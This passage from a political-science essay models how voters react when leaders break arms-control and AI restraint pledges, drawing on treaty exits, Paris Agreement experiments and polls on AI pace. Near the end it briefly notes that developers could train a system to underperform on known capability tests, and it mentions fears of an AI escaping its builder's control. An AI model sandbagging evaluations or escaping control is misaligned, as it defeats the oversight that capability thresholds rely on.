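| Prefer to cooperate with Russia | 49% | 47% | 31% |
| Want a US–Russian agreement to limit nuclear weapons | 90% | 94% | 89% |

Smeltz infers that Republicans backed the exit because a Republican president had ordered it. The last row alone does not establish this, since someone can want an agreement with Russia and also want to leave one that Russia is breaking. The middle rows strengthen the inference by showing that Republicans were less keen than Democrats on limiting Russia's power, so greater hostility to Russia does not explain their support for the exit. But Republicans may also have trusted treaties less to begin with, and without a poll from before Donald Trump raised the subject in October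 2018, we can't tell how many of the 72 percent he persuaded.

Whatever the cause, the withdrawal was popular among the voters Trump depended on, though most Americans outside his party disliked it. In a separate survey of international relations scholars, 90 percent of liberals, 82 percent of moderates and 51 percent of conservatives opposed it.

In Europe, governing and opposition parties have mostly agreed on treaty withdrawals. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention banning anti-personnel landmines in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia and decided to leave after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their parliaments approved the exits by wide margins. When governing and opposition parties agree that a limit has become dangerous, voters hear few politicians describe the exit as a breach, and an opposition that voted for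 it can't easily campaign against it at the next election. The landmine exits also differ from the end of the test moratorium because the rival, Russia, had never joined the convention. Its neighbours had accepted a one-sided limit in calmer years and left when they came to think they needed the mines more.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. A leader who lets a treaty expire does not have to break it or announce a withdrawal, so voters have less to object to, and few Americans had heard much about New START anyway. Leaders who want to end a limit may find it easier to avoid a fight at home if the treaty has an expiry date.

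### How an exit changes what supporters want

In the cases so far, D mostly already existed among voters. The INF figures suggest that leaders may also create it. The best evidence that they do comes from experiments on the Paris Agreement, in which governments pledge to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran the experiments in the United States and Argentina and summarise them in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026).

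The American survey took place in early January 2025, just before Trump's second inauguration, when people suspected he would leave the agreement but could not be sure. Respondents read expert projections that the United States would probably withdraw, would probably stay, or might do either. Those who expected withdrawal supported the agreement less than the others, and the effect was strongest among Republicans. Trump announced the exit on 20 January. Arias and Bassan-Nygate surveyed some of the same people again between 23 January and 27 February, and found that the share of Republicans who supported the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points.

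The 9.3 points come from a comparison over time, with no comparison group of Republicans who had missed the news. Other events in the first weeks of the new administration could have affected opinion, and the people who answered a second survey may not be typical. The January experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned the projections that respondents read, and its result was in the same direction. The forecast had an effect even though respondents read only that their country was likely to leave the agreement, with no speech by Trump or argument against it.

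Arias and Bassan-Nygate think the president's supporters took the withdrawal as evidence that the agreement was not worth much. Party loyalty would produce the same result. Some people may also have seen little point in backing an agreement their country had left, but that should have moved Democrats about as much as Republicans.

For a leader weighing an exit, the result means that the voters who judge the decision will not want quite the same things as the voters who were there before it. Let S be the amount by which the exit itself raises D. The net gain from leaving is then

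D + S − P − K

If every Republican who stopped supporting the Paris Agreement began to oppose it, the gap between opponents and supporters in the party would grow by 18.6 points. If they all became undecided, it would grow by 9.3. In an invented case, a leader's supporters at first prefer by 3 points to stay in an agreement (D = −3) and would take off 12 points for a broken promise (P = 12, K = 0). Without any persuasion, the leader loses 15 points among them by leaving. A persuasion effect (S) of 9.3 cuts the loss to about 6 points, and one of 18.6 turns it into a gain of nearly 4. This assumes that a change of mind about the agreement changes approval of the leader by the same amount, which favors the leader, but it shows how leaving can lose a leader much less support than it seemed likely to beforehand.

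The gain is smaller in the country as a whole. If the leader's party makes up a third of the electorate and nobody else changes their view, S is between 3 and 6 points overall. A leader who needs votes from outside the party can't count on persuasion to offset the loss of support.

The promise penalty was probably low in this case because an earlier president had joined the agreement, so Trump was not going back on his own word. He was arguably keeping it, since Friedhoff and Goldsmith's *Despite US Withdrawal from Paris Agreement, Majority Still Supports It* describes his first withdrawal, in 2017, as a long-standing campaign promise. A voter who cared most about consistency might have thought less of him for staying in. Newly elected leaders often face this conflict between what the country has promised foreigners and what they themselves have promised voters. The experiments on broken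 promises leave it out because they involve only one president and one promise.

Argentines responded much as Americans had. When they read that Argentina might leave the Paris Agreement, they supported the agreement less and became slightly less concerned about climate change. Their support for international law also declined, apparently because they thought less of human rights and security institutions. Their views of economic bodies and other environmental agreements hardly changed. In the United States, Republicans who read that withdrawal was likely also became less supportive of international law, though their support did not fall further once Trump had acted. Leaving one agreement may therefore make it slightly easier to leave another, even in an unrelated field.

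News that the United States had left did not reduce Argentines' support for the agreement. Leaders seem to move opinion mainly among people who already follow them, and a foreign president has few such followers. This is mildly good news for limits with many members, because one country's exit need not turn the other publics against them. It helps less when a limit binds only two rivals, because after one leaves, the other is restraining itself alone, which Americans refused to support in the 1950s.

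Leaders also seem to persuade voters only about the agreement itself. The prospect of leaving Paris did not change Americans' underlying beliefs about climate change. Nine in ten Republicans still wanted a nuclear agreement with Russia in the month their president left one. In Gelpi and Assaf's study, Republicans followed their party on the Iran agreement but not on using nuclear weapons. Voters seem to keep the goal and let the leader decide whether a particular agreement serves it. If so, the large majorities that polls regularly find for limiting some weapon do little to protect any actual limit, because a leader can leave the treaty, promise a better one, and keep the support of people who like arms control.

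### Which limits leaders choose to end

Leaders decide when to leave, so these cases have the selection bias that has made audience costs so hard to find in history. Kennedy resumed testing only after the Soviets had. Trump left the INF Treaty after years of American complaints that Russia was cheating, and he left the Paris Agreement, which his party had never much liked. Governments left the landmine treaty while Russia was fighting the largest European war since 1945. No leader in these cases abandoned an arms limit that the rival was plainly keeping and that the leader's own supporters valued. Voters would be most likely to punish a leader for doing that, which is presumably why leaders avoid it.

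Any effect of public opinion should appear among the limits that survived. Graham offers a possible example in the 1963 test ban treaty. Underground tests by both sides repeatedly violated it, yet it is the only nuclear agreement Washington and Moscow made before 1980 that never became the subject of a public quarrel over compliance. Graham argues that this is because the treaty was so popular that conservative politicians saw nothing to gain by attacking it.

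The treaty may have survived because it had few opponents, rather than because the public supported it. It left underground testing legal, and to win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised them more tests and a standing ability to resume testing in the atmosphere. A limit that restricts the military so little needs little public support to survive. The two explanations would predict different outcomes only if a popular limit began to block something that a government badly wanted to build.

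## AI restraint pledges: what states have promised and what voters want

Advanced AI could become that case. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that most of the public would like a slower pace, but President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he worries that China would gain an advantage. So far, the commitments the United States and China have made mostly concern how militaries use AI, and a government could keep all of them while building the most capable systems it can.

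### What states have promised

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 54 states had endorsed by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The declaration's ten measures, summarised in AGORA's policy database entry *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), ask governments to keep their use of military AI within international law, test systems rigorously, train staff and build in safeguards. The measures are not legally binding, and Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes that they preserve each state's ability to develop and use AI for military purposes.

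The declaration is barely a restraint pledge, because it concerns how carefully a state builds military AI rather than whether it builds it. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that a government tested a weapon too little, and the government holds the test records. The leader could also reply that the testing was rigorous enough.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping came closer to a promise of restraint when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of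 the meeting made the same point, so both governments put it in writing.

Neither government defined human control. A computer with the authority to launch missiles would plainly violate the statement, but it is less clear whether an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control. Nuclear command systems are also secret, so voters would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or after a launch. And few voters are likely to want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war, so a president would gain little at home by giving one that authority, even if there were no promise against it.

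During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to talk about AI but did not promise to refrain from anything. They set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American account was almost the same, except that it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

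Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from Bessent. One was that people must always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", while the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

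These are different promises. A ship's defences that shot down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break the first version but not the second. "Involved" could also describe an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets at once. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

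China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. In it, Xi proposes that the two countries "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The wording of the agreement comes from Bessent's remarks on CNBC, so Trump could disown it as Bessent's, and Xi could deny having agreed to anything. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree on joint wording. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, suggests that Trump is unlikely to accept anything much broader.

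| Commitment | What it covers | A clear breach | What a leader could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | How states test, oversee and use military AI | Fielding a weapon with no testing | Whether the testing was rigorous enough |
| US–Chinese statement, 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Giving a computer authority to launch | How much time and information the human needs |
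| Understanding described by Bessent, 2026 | All military decisions, or only major operations | A major attack that no human approved | What "major" and "involved" mean |

Companies have sometimes promised more than states. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that commitment in February 2025. Any punishment of a company has to come from employees, customers or investors rather than voters, so experiments about presidents are a poor guide to how severe it would be.

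### Whether Americans want AI to slow down

In February 2026, 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The result was almost the same in late September, when 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow" in a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans are also concerned about AI in the military.

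These answers give a rough idea of D, the policy preference. Suppose everyone who thinks AI is developing too fast would approve only of a president who held it back, and everyone else only of one who did not. In the AP-NORC poll, D would then be −28 (36 minus 64). It would be −52 among Democrats, 76 percent of whom said "too fast", and −8 among Republicans, 54 percent of whom did.

The assumption tends to overstate support for restraint. A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills without wanting the government to forbid anything. Others may want rules for products already on sale but have no view on whether a lab should train a stronger system. The figure for Republicans is so close to zero that correcting a modest overstatement would change its sign.

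The gap between the parties may also have widened. In a YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June, 66 percent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, only 5 points fewer than Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll in September, the gap was 22 points. Republicans may have been following Trump, as they seem to have done on the Paris Agreement. But the two organisations recruit respondents and word their questions differently, which could also produce a difference this large. Even if Trump did sway Republicans, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his performance on AI.

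### What happens when the question mentions China

A limit on AI would be easier to accept if China accepted it too. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The parties agreed about human control but differed more over competing with other countries. But people could rate both goals as very important, so the poll does not show which they would choose over the other.

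When Fox News asked voters to choose, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Women, Democrats and people under 30 were more likely to favour caution, but a majority of every group did.

This is good evidence that mentioning China does not by itself make most Americans want a race, but weaker evidence that they would accept falling behind. The careful option did not say that China would go ahead in the meantime, so respondents could choose it while assuming that the United States would keep its lead. "Careful" is also an easy word to agree with, and the option still allowed development, so a president who trained a powerful new system after a year of safety tests could claim to have done what the 80 percent wanted.

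In the hydrogen bomb polls of 1955, D differed by about 100 points depending on whether the Soviets would stop too. The comparable questions about AI would be whether the United States should stop training more powerful systems even if China continues, and then whether it should stop if China stops too. A respondent who answers "too fast" could say no to the first question and yes to the second.

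Xi does not face a competitive election, so Chinese citizens could not vote him out for breaking a promise, even if they disliked it. In an agreement between the United States and China, American voters might help enforce the American side, but the United States would need another way to check China's side. That difference could make Americans less willing to hold their own leader to the agreement.

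### Autonomous weapons and an adversary that has them

Experiments on public attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are more relevant to this question. Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) observed that earlier surveys had found widespread American opposition but had asked about the weapons "in a vacuum". In its two survey experiments, Americans became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they had reason to fear that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops.

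The result fits the older polls on nuclear testing, but it is better evidence that a rival's conduct changes opinion, because Horowitz randomly assigned the information about adversaries. It also suggests that opposition to a weapon may weaken when a government explains why it wants one. Many people oppose autonomous weapons in the abstract, but any government that proposed building them would point to what an adversary was doing or how many soldiers the weapons would save.

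Advanced AI differs from autonomous weapons in two ways that make the result hard to apply to it directly. An autonomous weapon mainly endangers the people it is aimed at, but many people who want AI to slow down fear that a powerful system could escape the control of the country that built it. They would see a Chinese system as an added danger, but would not expect an American one to protect them from it. News that China was racing ahead might therefore raise D less than it would for a weapon. On the other hand, advanced AI has economic uses that autonomous weapons lack, so a country would lose more by falling behind.

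Neither Horowitz nor the pollsters asked how people would judge a leader who broke a promise about AI. Estimates of the promise penalty, P, and the reward for keeping a promise, K, therefore have to come from experiments on other subjects or from assumptions.

### One pledge, worked through

Suppose an American president pledges, as none has yet done, that the United States will not allow anyone to train an AI system that can do the work of a whole AI research team without human help. The president names the tests that will determine whether a system has this ability and says that China has made the same promise. The president would break the pledge by letting a company or government laboratory train such a system.

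The first step is to estimate what voters would want without a promise. The AP-NORC figures suggested a D of −28, but those respondents were judging the general pace of AI, and some would not support a ban. If we instead assume that, with no promise made, 55 percent would approve of a president who held back and 40 percent would approve of one who went ahead, D is −15.

For the promise penalty, assume 6 points, the rough average of Levy and colleagues' war experiment and its replication. For K, which those experiments did not measure, assume zero. The net gain from breaking the pledge is

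D − P − K = −15 − 6 − 0 = −21

Approval is 34 percent if the president breaks the pledge and 55 percent if the president keeps it. The promise itself accounts for only 6 points of that 21-point gap. The other 15 come from voters who would have disliked the system anyway, so the gap overstates how strongly voters enforce the pledge.

**The president says that the rival has cheated.** Assume that news of Chinese cheating raises D by 30 points, from −15 to +15. This is less than a third of the swing in the 1955 polls. Assume also that P falls from 6 to 3, because some voters think that the pledge lapsed when China broke it, as many Americans seem to think about the laws of war. The net gain becomes

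15 − 3 − 0 = +12

The president is now 12 points more popular for breaking the pledge. Even if the penalty for breaking it were 12 points, as in the original war experiment, the president would still gain 3. For the pledge to hold, the penalty (P) and the credit for keeping the promise (K) would have to total more than 15 points. With a P of 3, voters would have to give the president more than 12 points of credit for keeping the promise after China had broken it.

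The president can gain overall even if China has not cheated, as long as enough voters believe it has. If those who believe it react as in the second calculation and the others as in the first, the threshold is about 64 percent of the public. In 1961 nobody had to take Kennedy's word that the Soviets had resumed testing, because they had announced it and the explosions were detectable. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and the evidence of cheating might be an intelligence report that the president describes but does not publish. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, voters largely forgave a president who cited new information of this kind.

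Inspectors could make it harder for a president to invent a Chinese violation. A pledge might, for instance, lapse only if an outside body found that China had trained a forbidden system. The president could still accuse China without such a finding, but the opposition could point out that there was none. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would not provide this check, since each government would decide for itself what to report.

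**The breach is secret.** Now return to the case where China is keeping its promise. If voters never learn that the president has allowed the training run, approval stays at 55 percent, just as if the president had kept the pledge. Assume a 20 percent chance that a leak exposes the breach before the next election, and a further loss of 5 points for the cover-up. The expected change in approval is

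0.2 × (−21 − 5) = −5.2

If a breach has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, a 26-point penalty from voters deters the president about as much as a certain penalty of 5 points. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is only 1.3 points. Raising the chance of exposure from 20 to 40 percent deters a breach as much as doubling the penalty would, and is probably easier to do.

Much of the work would be done openly. A company could build the data centre, hire the researchers and train a system just below the threshold without breaking the pledge, just as both governments prepared for nuclear tests during the moratorium. By the time a leak revealed that the company had crossed the threshold, the system would exist. Voters would then have to decide whether to give it up, possibly while a rival was trying to catch up. D could be much higher for that decision than for the decision whether to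 build it.

A president who wants the system for strategic reasons and expects voters to object has a reason to break the pledge secretly, whereas one who would break it to gain popularity does not. Voters are therefore least able to enforce the pledge against a government with strategic reasons to break it, unless someone outside that government can see what it is doing.

**The wording is vague.** Suppose the president had promised only to avoid "recklessly powerful" systems. The effect depends on what the wording lets voters believe. Some may accept that the new system is very powerful but agree that the pledge never covered it. If half of the public reasons this way, P falls from 6 to 3, but the president still loses 18 points because most of the loss came from D.

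Others may accept the president's claim that the system is not especially powerful. They see neither a broken promise nor an action they dislike, so they react as if the president had held back. If half the public believes the claim, the loss falls from 21 points to 10.5. The voters in the North Korea experiment who forgave a president for not carrying out a vague nuclear threat knew which weapons the president had used, but people who read about a new AI system cannot easily judge what it can do. The company that trained it will usually know the most about its abilities and have a reason to play them down.

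A precise threshold helps the public judge whether a leader has broken a pledge, but only while people trust the tests. Developers can train a system to perform badly on a known test, or split one system into several that each stay below the limit. A president can also say the tests are outdated, which is a more plausible excuse than most because the technology changes quickly and the claim may be true.

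**The president is a hawk.** If voters trust a hawk's restraint more than a dove's, news of Chinese cheating should raise D less for a hawk. Assume that it raises D to +5 for a hawk and +15 for a dove. With the penalty P at 3, the hawk gains 2 points by breaking the pledge and the dove gains 12. If the penalty stayed at 6, the hawk would lose 1 point by breaking the pledge and would do better to keep it.

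The hawk's advantage may disappear among the voters who matter most to a hawkish president. Under the earlier assumptions, D starts at −8 among Republicans rather than −15. If news of cheating raises D by the same 20 points, it reaches +12, and a Republican hawk gains 9 points among Republicans by breaking the pledge.

| Situation (all numbers assumed) | D | P | Net gain from breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
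| China keeps its promise | −15 | 6 | −21 |
| The same, but half of voters think the pledge does not apply | −15 | 3 | −18 |
| The same, but half think the system is not powerful | – | – | −10.5 |
| The same, but secret, with a 20 percent chance of exposure | −15 | 6, plus 5 for the cover-up | −5.2 |
| Voters believe that China cheated | +15 | 3 | +12 |
| Voters believe that China cheated, and the president is a hawk | +5 | 3 | +2 |

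The last column is meant to show which assumptions matter, not to forecast. When China is complying, doubling P to 12 increases the loss from 21 points to 27, which would change few presidents' minds, while moving D by 30 points turns the loss into a gain. An AI pledge of this kind probably depends much more on what voters believe about the rival than on how much they dislike broken promises, and that belief is what a president can most easily influence.

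### An experiment on a broken AI pledge

A survey experiment could replace most of these assumptions with evidence. Respondents would read about a president deciding whether to allow the system described above. The president would have promised not to allow it, said nothing, or threatened to build it before anyone else, and would then either go ahead or hold back. This gives six versions of the story.

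| What the president said | Allows the system | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not train it" | Breaks the pledge | Keeps the pledge |
| Nothing | Acts without a promise | Refrains without a promise |
| "We will build it first" | Carries out the threat | Drops the threat |

The middle row gives D. Comparing the first two rows gives P in the left column and K in the right one. Comparing the last two rows shows what a president loses by dropping a threat to race and whether voters give any credit for carrying it out. Because each comparison includes a president who stayed silent, the experiment would fill the main gap in Levy and colleagues' study.

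Each story would come in two versions, for a total of 12 groups. In one version, inspectors confirm that China has not trained such a system, and in the other they find that it has, so respondents would not have to guess what China did.

The researchers would need roughly 1,090 people in each group, or about 13,000 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 6-point penalty under either version. A sample that size is expensive, though the experiments in seven democracies described earlier used more people. Testing whether the penalty falls from 6 points to 3 when China cheats would take about 35,000 people in the four relevant groups alone, so it is probably not feasible.

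Measuring the effect of China's conduct on D would cost much less, because it needs only the four groups in which the president says nothing. If D moves from −15 to +15, about 175 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting both the negative and the positive value. A researcher with a small budget could start there. If D stayed well below zero even when China had cheated, voters would support restraint with or without a promise. If it rose far above zero, no plausible penalty would protect the pledge, and there would be less reason to pay for the other groups.

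Further versions could test the conditions in the worked example. Some respondents would learn of the Chinese breach from inspectors and others only from the president, to see whether an unsupported accusation is enough. The pledge could name a capability or only promise caution. The president could have a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and the breach could be revealed by an announcement or a leak. Varying all of these at once would multiply the number of groups, so the researchers would do better to vary one or two at a time.

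They would also have to decide how to describe the AI system. Calling it dangerous would turn people against it and mentioning cures for diseases would make them want it, so either description would move D before the president had done anything. The story could give every respondent the same short list of risks and benefits, then tell half of them that the system had caused an accident. If respondents punished the president for breaking the pledge only if they read about the accident, they would be reacting to the outcome rather than the broken pledge, as Nomikos and Sambanis suspect voters do with threats.
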